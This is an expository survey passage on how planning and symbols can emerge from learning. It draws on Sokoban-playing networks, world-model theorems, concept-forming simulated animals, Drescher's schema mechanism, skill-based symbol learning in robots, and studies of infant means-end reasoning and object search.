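The Sokoban results suggest that some problems require more computation per move than a quick reaction allows. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) formalise this by treating a policy as a program with a limited number of steps to choose each action. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, for any such limit there is a task on which every policy within the limit does far worse than some policy with a sufficiently larger limit. They also prove that a limited policy can match the best one on every training problem and still fail on infinitely many longer problems. Both proofs use specially constructed tasks, so they do not show how common such tasks are.

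Ghugare and colleagues built a small network that applies the same layer repeatedly before acting, and trained it on 31 tasks, including light-switch puzzles and simulated robot control. It generally did better with more repetitions, often up to about five. On problems longer than those in training, it did better than networks with up to five times as many parameters. The network has no board-shaped memory, so repeated computation can help without one. The benefit of repetition was large in tasks that required many steps of foresight and slight in some navigation tasks. This benefit alone does not show that the network contains a plan.

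### Networks that learn how to learn

Reward training can also produce a new way of learning. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). They trained a recurrent network by a model-free rule on many rounds of a task like Daw and colleagues' two-step task. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. They then froze its connections, so it could store any further learning only in its changing activity.

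The frozen network still adjusted its choices from trial to trial, in the pattern that distinguishes a planner from a habit learner on that task. Slow, model-free learning in the network's connections had produced a faster learning process in its activity, which behaved like a model-based learner. Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in the same way.

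However, a learned rule linking the last result to the next choice could produce the same pattern, as it could in human players, and the network received the inputs that such a rule needs. The pattern is therefore good evidence that reward training can produce a learning strategy, but weak evidence that the strategy includes looking ahead. The Sokoban studies provide stronger evidence of planning because researchers read the agent's plan before it acted and changed its behaviour by changing the plan.

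### What a competent agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that does well at many long tasks must have learned how the world responds to its actions.

They assume a world with a finite number of states, fixed rules, at least two actions, and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal, and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth n is the length of the longest list. The agent is competent to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal up to that depth its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

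Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that an investigator can compute such an estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error no greater than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 11 and at most 0.07 at depth 101.

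In the proof, an investigator offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 per cent of the time. The investigator has the robot choose between two goals for ten pushes, having the door open at most r times or having it open more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one goal. The second goal is the better bet when r is 6, with a 65 per cent chance of success, and the first is better when r is 7, with a 62 per cent chance. A competent robot therefore switches from the second goal to the first as r rises from 6 to 7, and the investigator can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. The estimate is more precise with more pushes and less precise if the robot has a higher failure rate.

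Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an investigator can learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that is perfect at goals it must reach in a single step, because such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work. This fits Kirsh's claim that a creature doesn't need to represent the future when the best next step is always the one that looks best now.

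Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right move for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem without making predictions. Sokoban also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, because a player who pushes a box into a corner cannot get it out. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the Sokoban network learned part of a world model.

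*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they cannot fully observe. Cifuentes points out that the second extension is odd because it covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If goals are instead stated in terms of what the agent can observe, it may need no knowledge of the underlying world.

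Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the condition of competence at every goal. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that acts only on its present state will do worse than that rate allows on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test an agent one transition at a time, and show that good performance on goals involving a single transition implies an accurate estimate of that transition. On this view, an agent may model the steps it depends on accurately and everything else poorly, which is also a more plausible description of an animal.

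Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how abilities such as planning arose in nature without relying on special pressures such as scarce resources or complex societies. An animal that had to solve simple navigation problems at the first attempt, because failure might kill it, would have needed a world model. But the theorem concerns what a competent agent contains, and natural selection does not require near-perfect success at a wide range of goals. Any account of how planning evolved must still include why some animals needed that competence, which the theories about resources and societies are meant to explain.

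### From training to evolution and childhood

The Sokoban network began with random connections and no planner, but after training it formed plans that an investigator could read and alter. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that reasoning about what is absent can never develop from learning which actions are rewarded. The network had no human reasoning to copy, unlike a language model, which learns from text that people wrote.

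The network's training was much more informative than natural selection, however. The algorithm calculates which way to change each connection, while selection can only keep or discard whole animals that happen to vary. Guez and colleagues also avoided the bootstrap problem by giving points for each box. The mixture of easy and hard levels probably helped too. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of those levels than networks trained on more, and Guez and colleagues think this is because a large set provides easier levels to start from. Similar planning might evolve by mutation and selection, but these experiments do not show how likely that is.

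The training also differs from childhood. At one step a second, a billion steps would take about 32 years without sleep, all spent on one game. The 250 million steps of Bush and colleagues' agent would take eight years. A child learns to plan in far less time while learning many other things, so she probably relies on inherited structure, knowledge from other activities or other people's help.

The planning also depended heavily on the task. Players who don't look ahead do badly in Sokoban, and Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey gained from planning only in certain landscapes. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in an agent that played a simplified Pac-Man, but they say it is unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

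The architecture is a more serious concern. The network's memory is shaped like the board, with the same local connections at every square, which builds in the assumption that things affect their neighbours in the same way everywhere. A connection that shifts activity by one square is already close to a model of a push. The memory network without this layout scored much lower and gained nothing from extra time. Some evidence suggests that the design is not essential. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with no memory and in one that made only a single pass per move. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a network with no memory, but could not reproduce their other main results there. The layout may be comparable to inherited wiring whose details are filled in by learning.

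The studies also leave open whether planning grew out of the network's simpler skills or alongside them. The network must have learned to walk up to boxes and push them, but nobody has yet trained networks without such a skill and compared them with networks that have it. The board is also in full view, so only its future is absent, and the parts of the network that represent that future are tied to the board's squares. A traveller packing for a trip has to combine ideas about weather, clothes and meetings that she did not learn together, and the Sokoban studies do not test that ability.

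## Building concepts and symbols from sensing and acting

The Sokoban network plans routes on a board that its designers had already divided into squares. A traveller's senses do not divide the world into units such as "Thursday" and "coat". A system that starts with only sensors and movements has to build such units before it can reason with them.

The builders of knowledge-based systems skipped this step by typing the units in, which led to the symbol grounding problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. If a program defines "coat" only by other words, such as "garment" and "warm", and defines those by further words, the definitions never connect "coat" to an actual coat. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round (Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues, *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, 2015). An agent can give a word meaning through its own sensing and acting, or define it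 by words that already have meaning, but the second method works only after somebody has used the first. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo and a colleague proposed a strict test for any solution, the zero semantical commitment condition, which requires that the agent start with no built-in meanings and receive none ready-made from outside.

### Regions of sensor readings

Gershenson tried to build such units from sensing and acting with a program called KEBA ("Knowledge Emerging from Behaviour" Architecture). Its simulated animals had reached the second of his five stages. In *Adaptive Development of Koncepts in Virtual Animats*, he spells "koncept" with a k to distinguish his undemanding notion from other people's.

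The animals live among food, rocks, lightning and rain. Nine sensors register qualities such as redness, smell, loudness and hardness. Six more inputs give the animal's energy, hunger and thirst and show which of its three actions (eating, drinking or doing nothing) it is performing. Each input is a number from 0 to 1, so the animal's situation at any moment is a point in a 15-dimensional space.

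A koncept is a region of that space with a blurred edge. If d is the distance from the present point to the region's centre, and r₁ and r₂ are its inner and outer radius, the point belongs to the region to the degree

C(d) = 1 if d ≤ r₁

C(d) = 1 − (d − r₁)/(r₂ − r₁) if r₁ < d < r₂

C(d) = 0 if d ≥ r₂

Suppose the centre of a food koncept has redness 0.9 and greenness 0.1, and the animal senses 0.72 and 0.34, with everything else the same. The differences are 0.18 and 0.24, so by Pythagoras the distance is 0.3. With radii of 0.2 and 0.6, the thing counts as food to degree 0.75.

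KEBA builds and uses these regions as follows:

1. When the readings have been steady for a while and fall inside no existing region, it creates a new region centred on them.
2. It moves a region slightly towards the readings that fall inside it, so a koncept can follow a food that slowly changes colour.
3. It treats the activity of the regions as a new set of readings and groups those in the same way, which gives koncepts of a second level, then a third.
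4. It links each koncept to the actions. When an outcome agrees with a koncept's strongest link, because the animal took that action and it helped or took another and it did not, the link goes to 1. When the outcome disagrees, the link goes to 0.
5. To choose an action, it adds up, over all active koncepts, the degree of membership times the strength of the link times (level + 1)². The action with the highest total wins, and a second-level koncept counts nine times as much as a raw reading.

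Hunger rose with time, fell when an animal ate food, and rose further when it tried to eat a rock. Animals that did nothing died after about 4,500 time steps, and animals that acted at random usually died sooner. Animals with KEBA learned to eat the right things and lived much longer, though some died too. They survived even when Gershenson added noise of up to 0.5 to their sensors. With more noise, they formed no useful koncepts and did about as well as animals that acted at random.

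The higher levels did not help the animals survive. Noisy sensors prevented higher-level koncepts from forming, and the animals survived without them. Gershenson concludes that an animal with only raw sensor readings linked to its actions could survive in this world, and that higher koncepts would be useful only to a creature with a more complex body and more complicated tasks. An animal may be able to build abstract units long before it has any use for them, in which case selection would not favour the ability.

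More complicated actions might not have been enough, either. In Gershenson's world, rain turns into food after 50 steps. A koncept's activity fades gradually, so the rain koncept is still partly active when the food appears, and KEBA can group the two in a second-level region. Gershenson interprets such a region as an "if … then" rule. But suppose the activity for rain had fallen to 0.4 by the time the activity for food reached 1. The new region's centre is then at (0.4, 1). The next time it rains, the activities are at (1, 0), about 1.2 away and far outside the region. The region becomes active only after the food has appeared. KEBA has no way to fill in the missing activity for food, so the animal cannot use the region to wait beside the rain.

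Gershenson says his approach "dissolves" the symbol grounding problem, because koncepts get their meaning from perception and action. Koncepts do have a connection with the world that typed-in words lack. But the traveller also has to predict with her units and recombine them, and KEBA's animals don't do either.

### Predictions, and an item for what is out of sight

Gary Drescher of MIT had already designed a mechanism that makes predictions. He wanted to model Piaget's account of infancy, and first sketched the mechanism in *Suggestions for Genetic A. I.* (1980), using "genetic" as Piaget did, to refer to development. He presented the full version in his thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), and in a 1991 book. Robert Ramstad, also at MIT, later rebuilt most of the mechanism from Drescher's description and published the results as *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*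 (1993).

The mechanism controls a simulated robot with one hand and a movable gaze on a seven-by-seven grid. It has ten actions, such as moving the hand left, shifting the gaze forward and grasping. It also has about 140 inputs, which Drescher calls items, each either on or off. One is on when something touches the fingers, and another is on when an object appears at a certain place in the visual field. The mechanism has no information about which items relate to the hand, which relate to the eye, or which actions affect them.

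Its unit of knowledge is the schema, which has a context, an action and a result. The schema "something touches the fingers / grasp / holding something" predicts what grasping will lead to in that context. It does not recommend grasping, and it makes no prediction for other contexts. The mechanism finds such schemas by a method called marginal attribution:

1. It starts with one empty schema for each action, with no context and no result.
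2. For each action and each item, it compares how often the item switches on after that action with how often it switches on after others. Grasping seldom ends with the hand holding something, but hardly any other action ever does, so the mechanism creates the schema "grasp / holding something".
3. This schema usually fails. The mechanism compares its success when each item was on with its success when the item was off. Touch at the fingers makes a large difference, so the mechanism creates a copy of the schema with that item in its context.
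4. It repeats the third step on the new schema, adding further items as long as they make the prediction more reliable.

An item can be on, off or irrelevant in a context, so 140 items allow 3¹⁴⁰ contexts, or about 10⁶⁷. The mechanism avoids searching them by keeping one comparison per item, so it misses conditions that matter only in combination. If a drawer opened only when exactly one of two catches was up, and each catch was up half the time at random, pulling would succeed half the time whether a given catch was up or down, and the comparisons would not show that either catch mattered.

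Some schemas stay unreliable whatever the mechanism adds, because no item registers what they depend on. For example, one object on the grid moves among four places, at intervals averaging 200 time steps. Looking at one of these places reveals the object only about a quarter of the time, but if the robot has just seen it there, looking again ten steps later succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. The mechanism tracks how often a schema succeeds after its last attempt succeeded. When a schema is unreliable overall but usually succeeds again after a success, the mechanism creates a new item, which it switches on whenever it has evidence that the schema would succeed now.

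This synthetic item stays on after the gaze moves away. It goes off if the schema fails, and its state becomes unknown if no new evidence arrives for as long as that state usually lasts. The item records that the object is there although the robot cannot see it, so it is a representation in the strict sense, and it deals with the kind of absence that Clark and Toribio called representation-hungry. The mechanism can also use synthetic items in new schemas. In Drescher's own run, an item that stood for "there is something to touch at this place" became the context for a schema that predicted what the robot would see if it looked there.

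Ramstad ran his version 20 times with different random actions. Every run produced reliable schemas for moving the hand and the gaze from place to place, with a median of 33 for the hand. He concluded that Drescher's results came from the published ideas rather than an accident of the original program, although one kind of schema that Drescher reported never appeared. All but two runs stopped before 10,000 steps because they ran out of room for schemas or for combinations of items. The mechanism never deletes a schema, so it filled up even though its world had only 49 squares.

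Ramstad could not test Drescher's findings about objects out of sight because he did not finish building the goal-directed actions, by which the mechanism chains schemas to reach a chosen result. Those findings come from single runs, and Ramstad points out that Drescher never measured how well the robot reached its goals. Drescher therefore explains precisely how a system could come to represent something absent, but offers less evidence that his system used such representations to choose what to do.

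### What a plan needs to know about a skill

KEBA creates a koncept for any steady pattern, and Drescher's mechanism creates a schema for any regular effect. Neither has a way to decide which units are worth having. Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, look to action for a way to choose. When prey touches a jellyfish's tentacles, the jellyfish stings it, hauls it in and eats it without preparing for any of these steps. An animal that first makes sure the conditions for an action hold has begun to understand the action. If it repeats the action in many situations and extracts the required conditions and results that they share, it has formed a concept of the action.

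Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, assume that an agent already has skills, each of which is a controller that can start in certain situations, runs for a while and then stops. The set of situations in which a skill can start is its precondition. They prove that a planner needs exactly the preconditions and results of the agent's skills. They define a symbol as a name for a set of situations, together with a test for whether the agent's present situation belongs to that set.

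Suppose an agent starts somewhere in a set Z of situations and plans to use skill 1 and then skill 2. The plan is certain to work if and only if every situation in Z is in the precondition of skill 1, and every situation that skill 1 could lead to from Z is in the precondition of skill 2. Longer plans can be tested the same way, one step at a time. The test depends only on the skills' preconditions and the situations the skills could lead to, and any correct test must depend on these facts too.

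A robot's skills determine which positions it needs symbols for. In a ten-metre corridor, for example, its skill "go to the door" can start anywhere and always stops between 7.8 and 8.2 metres from the entrance. Its skill "open the door" can start anywhere between 7.5 and 8.5 metres, so the robot can always open the door after going to it. It needs a symbol for being at the door, but none for being at three metres or at 7.9, because neither skill requires such an exact position. If each skill always ends in its own fixed range, wherever it starts, the robot can draw a map with a point for each skill and an arrow from one to another whenever the first makes the second possible. It can then plan by following the arrows, without consulting its sensors.

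Skills that change only some things need a richer description. Opening a cupboard, for example, does not affect the cooler. In this description, a rule for each skill lists the facts that must hold beforehand and those that become true or false. Konidaris and colleagues developed such rules for a simulated playroom that the agent perceives through 33 changing numbers. Pressing the green button turns on the music if the agent's hand and eye are over the button and the light is on. A toy monkey cries out if a ball hits the bell while the music is on and the light is off, so to make it cry out the agent has to turn the light on, start the music and turn the light off again. Twenty symbols were enough, and a standard planner found the 13-step plan in under three milliseconds.

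They wrote that description by hand. When the agent learned the sets from 5,000 examples of each kind, small errors would have made the planner reject a plan that works. A hand moved over a button stops within 0.05 units of it, and pressing works from anywhere within that distance, but the agent learned one boundary of the pressing range as about 0.046, so the stopping range no longer fitted inside it. Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities. If the robot in the corridor were equally likely to stop anywhere between 7.3 and 8.2 metres, the set-based test would reject the plan, while the probabilistic one would give it a 78 per cent chance of success.

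### A bottle, a cooler and a cupboard

Konidaris and colleagues then used a two-armed robot called Anathema Device in a room with a cooler, a cupboard and a bottle. A bright light inside the cupboard prevented the robot from perceiving anything there, and the open cupboard door blocked the switch. The robot could not open either container while holding the bottle. Nobody programmed these constraints into its ten skills, which included driving to the cooler, opening the cupboard and picking up the bottle.

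After running its skills 167 times, the robot had 12 rules, with symbols that correspond to facts such as "at the cupboard", "not holding anything" and "cooler open". It formed no symbol for "bottle in the cupboard", because the bottle had to be there if it was in neither the cooler nor the gripper. Several rules were partly wrong. Because of an error in compressing the camera data, one included about a 4 per cent chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch. Another included about a 24 per cent chance that closing the cupboard would do so. The two rules for turning the switch included failures that Konidaris and colleagues attributed to errors in learning and compression.

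To move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, the robot first opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It then drove to the cupboard, turned off the light, opened the door and went back for the bottle. The planner found this sequence in five milliseconds and a plan for the reverse task in four. This is deliberation by the definition used here, since the planner worked out what each action would make possible before the robot moved. It also meets Kirsh's challenge in a small way, because taking the bottle at once would have looked like progress, but the robot would have had to put it down again. Konidaris and colleagues describe one execution of each plan, which demonstrates the method but does not measure how often it would succeed.

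The robot can recombine its symbols to plan for arrangements of doors, switch and bottle that it has never encountered, because each rule includes only the facts that matter to one skill. But "cupboard open" and "cooler open" are separate symbols, so the robot has no concept of "open" that it could apply to a refrigerator, as someone with Kirsh's concept of red can apply it to apples and to paint. *Learning Portable Representations* similarly criticises the method because the symbols belong to the task in which the robot learned them and do not generalise.

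### Learning what to call open

Robots that learn from the effects of their actions on many objects can form more general categories. In 2015 Emre Ugur and Justus Piater had a simulated robot act on single objects and then stack pairs of them. The program grouped the effects, learned to predict them from an object's appearance, and turned the groups into rules for a standard planner. A real robot then followed the planner's plans to build towers.

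In *DeepSym*, Ahmetoglu, Piater, Ugur and others (2020) replaced the separate grouping steps with one neural network. The network predicts an action's effect from the action and an image of the scene. It has a narrow middle layer whose units can only be on or off. With three such units, for example, it could distinguish only eight kinds of object, so it predicts best by giving the same code to objects that behave alike. A ball and a cylinder lying on its side may look different, but they can share a code if both roll away when pushed. The program then extracts probabilistic rules from these codes and passes them to an existing planner.

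Recent work concentrates on predicates, which are symbols with a blank that any suitable object can fill, such as "open(X)". *SkillWrapper* (2025) invents predicates for skills that a robot already has. In one comparison without this invention, the planner often produced plans that could not work, such as pulling an object from the bottom of a stack, so its success rate on complex tasks was much lower. Another comparison method attempted too many skills that failed, but a robot can invent predicates only from skills that succeed. The method's rules accumulated irrelevant conditions until it treated most possible actions as impossible. It did well at recognising impossible tasks because it judged almost everything impossible.

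In *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026), a robot learns new skills and new predicates from its failures. The system then adds candidate predicates one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a planning score. The score is higher when the resulting rules can reproduce the sequences of skills that worked and when the planner has to examine fewer possibilities. KEBA and Drescher's mechanism had no such basis for keeping one unit and discarding another. A predicate that distinguishes red cups from blue ones would be kept only if the colour affected what the robot could do.

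### What the designers had already chosen

Each of these systems relied on people for something, and a critic can say that people had thus done the difficult part.

| System | What people supplied | What the system built |
|---|---|---|
| KEBA | Inputs, three actions, patterns of movement, a reward for suitable eating and drinking | Regions, groups of regions, links to actions |
| Schema mechanism | About 140 on/off items, ten actions | Predictions, items for objects out of sight |
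| Anathema Device | Ten skills, a memory for hidden places, the choice of training actions, a planner | Symbols for preconditions and effects, 12 rules |
| DeepSym | A starting set of actions, a planner | Categories of objects and effects, rules |

The choice of features weakens these results least. Animals inherit sense organs too, and an on/off item for touch at the fingers provides little more than a nerve ending does. Drescher's mechanism would also learn the same things if someone shuffled its items, since it doesn't use their names. KEBA is more sensitive to how its designer set the scales. Hunger is one of its 15 dimensions and counts as much as redness, so if hunger rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the same food moves 0.8 from its earlier position. With an outer radius of 0.6, KEBA would create a separate koncept for the same food when the animal is hungry.

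Marker tags gave the robot in the bottle experiment more direct help, because its skills used them to locate the handles and the bottle. The learning procedure did not use the tags, but the symbols it found describe when skills that relied on the tags would work. Konidaris and colleagues also programmed the robot's memory, so that when a closed door hid the inside of the cupboard, the program filled in what the robot had last seen there. Drescher's synthetic items solve the same problem, but the later and more successful robot had the solution built in.

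The theorem of Konidaris and colleagues shows which symbols follow from a given set of skills. It doesn't explain where the skills come from, but animals and infants can acquire skills such as reaching by inheritance or trial and error, without reasoning. If symbols depend on skills in this way, the skills of an agent that can only adapt already determine which distinctions it would need if it began to plan. This is a more definite version of Gershenson's claim that concepts get their meaning from action, and it gives a reason to expect some reasoning to grow out of adaptive behaviour. It also implies that two creatures with different skills should form different symbols for the same room, which an experimenter could test by giving otherwise identical robots different grippers.

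*ExoPredicator* (2025) is more open to the objection that its vocabulary came from people. It gives a language model the existing predicates, the robot's goal and a record of failed attempts, and asks it to invent a few essential new predicates and write the code that tests for them. The model was trained on what people have written about doors, cups and switches. This may be a sensible way to build a useful robot, and the predicates are still tested against the robot's experience, but the method breaks the rule that an agent must not be given ready-made meanings. It also does not show how the first users of such predicates acquired them.

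The planner is the most important of these built-in parts, because it does the reasoning. Anathema Device learned what its actions require and achieve, but a program that people had written searched through the consequences. Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues add that brains probably contain distributed patterns of activity rather than the discrete tokens such a program manipulates. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, since the robot's symbols stood for probability distributions over sensor readings. We still need an explanation of how a brain could search through combinations of such patterns. None of these systems developed both its search and the units it searches over, since the Sokoban network learned to search but was given the squares of the board as units, and Anathema Device found its own units but was given the search.

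## What infants show

Nobody builds a planner or a set of ready-made units into an infant, although inheritance may supply something similar. A newborn sucks, grasps and looks around. By about two, the child searches for hidden toys, uses one object to fetch another and occasionally solves a problem before touching anything. Children are the one case in which researchers can watch reasoned behaviour appear in a creature that at first shows only adaptive behaviour. Researchers have to infer the causes of this change from its timing and from small differences in children's experience.

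### Thought as action turned inward

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, on whom Gershenson drew, based his account of infancy mainly on observations of his own three children. He held that thought is action carried out in the mind. With practice, an infant's reflexes become schemes, repeatable patterns of action such as grasping or shaking. The infant then combines these schemes, first in physical movements and eventually in the mind. Piaget called this the sensorimotor period and divided it into six stages.

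| Stage | Approximate age | What the infant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birth to 1 month | Exercises reflexes such as sucking |
| 2 | 1 to 4 months | Repeats actions on its own body, such as bringing a thumb to its mouth |
| 3 | 4 to 8 months | Repeats actions with interesting effects, such as shaking a rattle |
| 4 | 8 to 12 months | Uses one scheme to make way for another, such as pushing a hand aside to grasp a toy |
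| 5 | 12 to 18 months | Varies its actions and so finds new means, such as pulling a rug to bring a toy closer |
| 6 | 18 to 24 months | Finds a new means without first trying it out |

Piaget's best-known example of the last stage involves his daughter Lucienne at 16 months old. He put a watch chain in a matchbox and left a slit too narrow for her to reach the chain. She tried to get it out and failed. Then she looked at the slit, opened and closed her mouth several times, wider each time, put her finger in the slit and pulled the box open. Piaget thought that she was working out the solution with her mouth because she could not yet do so purely in her mind. If so, she was using an action off-line, much as reaCog does with its body model, though part of the movement was still visible. However, this is a single observation of one child, and she may have moved her mouth from effort or excitement.

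Piaget said little about how schemes work. Rutkowska objects in *Reassessing Piaget's Theory of Sensorimotor Intelligence* that he described them almost entirely through the behaviour they were supposed to explain. Drescher's schema mechanism was one attempt to specify how they work. Piaget also assumed that seeing and moving are unconnected at first, whereas later evidence suggests that some links between them exist before experience.

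### Pulling a cloth to reach a toy

An infant who pulls a cloth may get the toy on it by accident, because cloths are interesting to pull. Experimenters therefore have to test whether she pulls only when that would bring her the toy. Peter Willatts of the University of Dundee did this in *The stage-IV infant's solution of problems requiring the use of supports* (1984). Nine-month-olds chose the support that would bring them a new object over one that would bring a familiar object, while six-month-olds chose at random. The nine-month-olds also moved a barrier out of the way to reach the support, and they ignored the support when the object was not on it. Piaget had placed this understanding in the fifth stage, and Willatts suggested that earlier test procedures had hidden what younger infants could do.

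This ability seems to develop piece by piece. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) describe experiments in which seven-month-olds learned with training to pull a cloth to get a toy, or to push a button that dropped a shelf and brought a toy within reach. By eight months, infants pulled the cloth without training. *Means-end problem solving in infancy* (2019) followed 23 infants from six months to two years as they tried to get a toy resting on a towel or a turntable. They pulled the towel on purpose at 6.9 months but did not turn the turntable on purpose until 10.8 months. The first signs that learning carried over from one task to the other appeared at nine months.

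If infants had understood at seven months that a moving support carries whatever is on it, they should have mastered the turntable soon afterwards. The gap of almost four months suggests that they learned what each movement does and only later found what the two had in common. That order of learning would fit the theorem of Konidaris and colleagues, in which an agent's symbols depend on its skills. But turning is harder than pulling, because the infant may have to push one edge away to bring the toy closer, and this difficulty alone could explain the gap.

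### Searching in the wrong place

Tasks like these show that infants can use one thing to get another, but the toy is usually in view. Piaget's hiding game tests what infants do about an object they can't see. In the version that *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* describes, an experimenter hides a toy in a box under one of two lids, at place A, waits briefly, and pushes the box within the infant's reach. The infant gets the toy. After about six rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. Infants of about seven to ten months typically reach for A again, a mistake psychologists call the A-not-B error. By 12 months, according to *Connecting the Dots*, they typically reach for B.

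Piaget concluded that the younger infant does not yet understand that a toy exists independently of her own action of finding it at A. But Paul Harris found that ten-month-olds made more errors when they had to wait five seconds before searching than when they could search at once. *Investigating the social environment of the A-not-B search task* points out that nothing in Piaget's account explains why a delay should weaken an infant's knowledge of objects. *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions* reports that when Adele Diamond cut the delay to two or three seconds, infants who had made the error stopped making it. She proposed that the infant must both remember the new place and hold back a reach that has worked before.

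Esther Thelen, Gregor Schöner, Christian Scheier and Linda Smith proposed in 2001 that the error follows from how reaching and memory work together, and that it reveals nothing about a concept of objects. In their dynamic field model, u(x, t) is the strength of the infant's readiness, at time t, to reach in direction x. It changes according to

τ ∂u(x, t)/∂t = −u(x, t) + h + S(x, t) + ∫ w(x − x′) f(u(x′, t)) dx′

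This resembles the equation for Beer's evolved networks, with a continuous line of directions in place of separate neurons. Without input, u settles at a resting level h. The input S combines the sight of the two lids, the brief sight of the toy disappearing, and a trace left by earlier reaches. The function f is close to 0 when readiness is low and close to 1 when it is high, so only directions with high readiness influence others. Through w, they raise readiness in nearby directions and lower it in distant ones. When the box comes within reach, the infant reaches in the direction with the highest readiness.

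A simplified calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose that seeing the toy disappear at B produces an activity of 1, which falls to 37 per cent of its strength every three seconds, and that each earlier reach to A has left a lasting trace of 0.05. After six reaches to A, the traces add up to 0.3. Two seconds after the toy disappears, the activity at B is 0.51, which is more than 0.3, so the infant reaches for B. After five seconds it is 0.19, and she reaches for A. If she had reached for A only twice, the trace would be 0.1, and she would still reach for B after five seconds.

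To model an older infant, Thelen and colleagues raised the resting level h. Seeing the toy disappear at B then raises activity there enough for neighbouring directions to keep one another active, so the peak at B lasts after the toy is out of sight. The self-exciting neuron described earlier began to hold a memory in much the same way. The peak stands in for the location of the hidden toy and guides the infant's hand there, so it is a representation even though it forms in a system for reaching.

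Smith, Thelen and colleagues had already found effects that this kind of model explains well. Infants made the error even when there was no hidden toy and the experimenter only picked up and waved the lids. Infants who sat for the A rounds and stood for the B rounds mostly avoided it, presumably because the remembered reach no longer matched their posture. *Mindful movement and skilled attention* stresses that such changes improve an infant's search without teaching her anything about objects. However, the model does not explain why h rises during development. The modellers raised h by hand, and the model would behave the same whether h rose through practice at reaching or through brain growth that would have happened anyway.

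### What infants know before they can reach

Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon reject Piaget's order of events. Spelke argues that infants start with core knowledge, a few inherited systems that represent things like objects and number. In Rutkowska's summary of Spelke's theory, vision provides only an array of surfaces, and a conceptual system divides it into objects using fixed principles, such as that an object holds together and has boundaries.

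The main evidence comes from how long infants look. In 1985 Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up from the table and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. They then put a box in its path. In one event the screen stopped at the box, and in another it swung all the way over, through the space the box had occupied. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already grown tired of the full swing. They showed no such preference when the box stood beside the screen's path. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen and let them see her add a second. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one doll than when it revealed two.

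Van de Walle reports in *Bases for object individuation in infancy* that even infants of two and a half months seem to expect objects to follow continuous paths. Infants first reach for stationary objects between four and six months, so they could not have learned this by handling things. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023), Woo reports five experiments with 117 infants. Three-month-olds who could not yet reach soon learned whether a particular person was reaching for an object or for a place, after seeing her reach repeatedly. This is evidence against the view, which many psychologists had held, that infants come to see reaching as purposeful by reaching for things themselves.

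Looking time is a crude measure, however. An infant may look longer at something because it is surprising, new or moving more, or because it is familiar and she has not finished examining it. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues argued that infants of five and a half months simply prefer to watch the screen that swings farther. Attempts to repeat Wynn's experiment gave mixed results. In 2017 Christodoulou, Lac and Moore pooled 12 such studies, with 550 infants, and found a reliable but modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation, probably somewhat inflated because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The effect therefore seems real, but infants could produce it either by counting the dolls or by noticing that the scene contained less than they expected.

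A harder problem for core knowledge is that young children sometimes fail to act on it. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood let two-year-olds search for a toy that they had seen fall behind a screen. They showed no sign of taking into account that solid surfaces stop and support falling things, though much younger infants appear to know this when researchers measure their looking. Children aged two and a half succeeded.

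Some failures to search come from clumsiness. *Inability of 5-month-old infants* argues that infants of that age fail to pick up one object standing on another because they knock the edge of the lower one, and not, as Piaget thought, because they fail to see two objects. But clumsiness does not explain everything. Infants search more for an object when the lights go out than when a cover hides it. Shinskey and Munakata (2003) give two possible explanations. Infants may know that the toy is there but lack the skill to remove the cover. Or their memory of the toy may be strong enough to survive darkness but too weak to survive the sight of a cover where the toy used to be. If memory has degrees of strength, a three-month-old's looking and a two-year-old's failed search need not contradict each other, because a faint memory might be enough to notice an odd result but not to choose where to search.

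Spelke and Baillargeon may therefore be right about what infants know, while something like Piaget's timetable still holds for reasoned behaviour. An infant whose knowledge of objects affects only her looking isn't yet using it to choose what to do. The use of that knowledge in action would still have to develop, and practice at acting could contribute.

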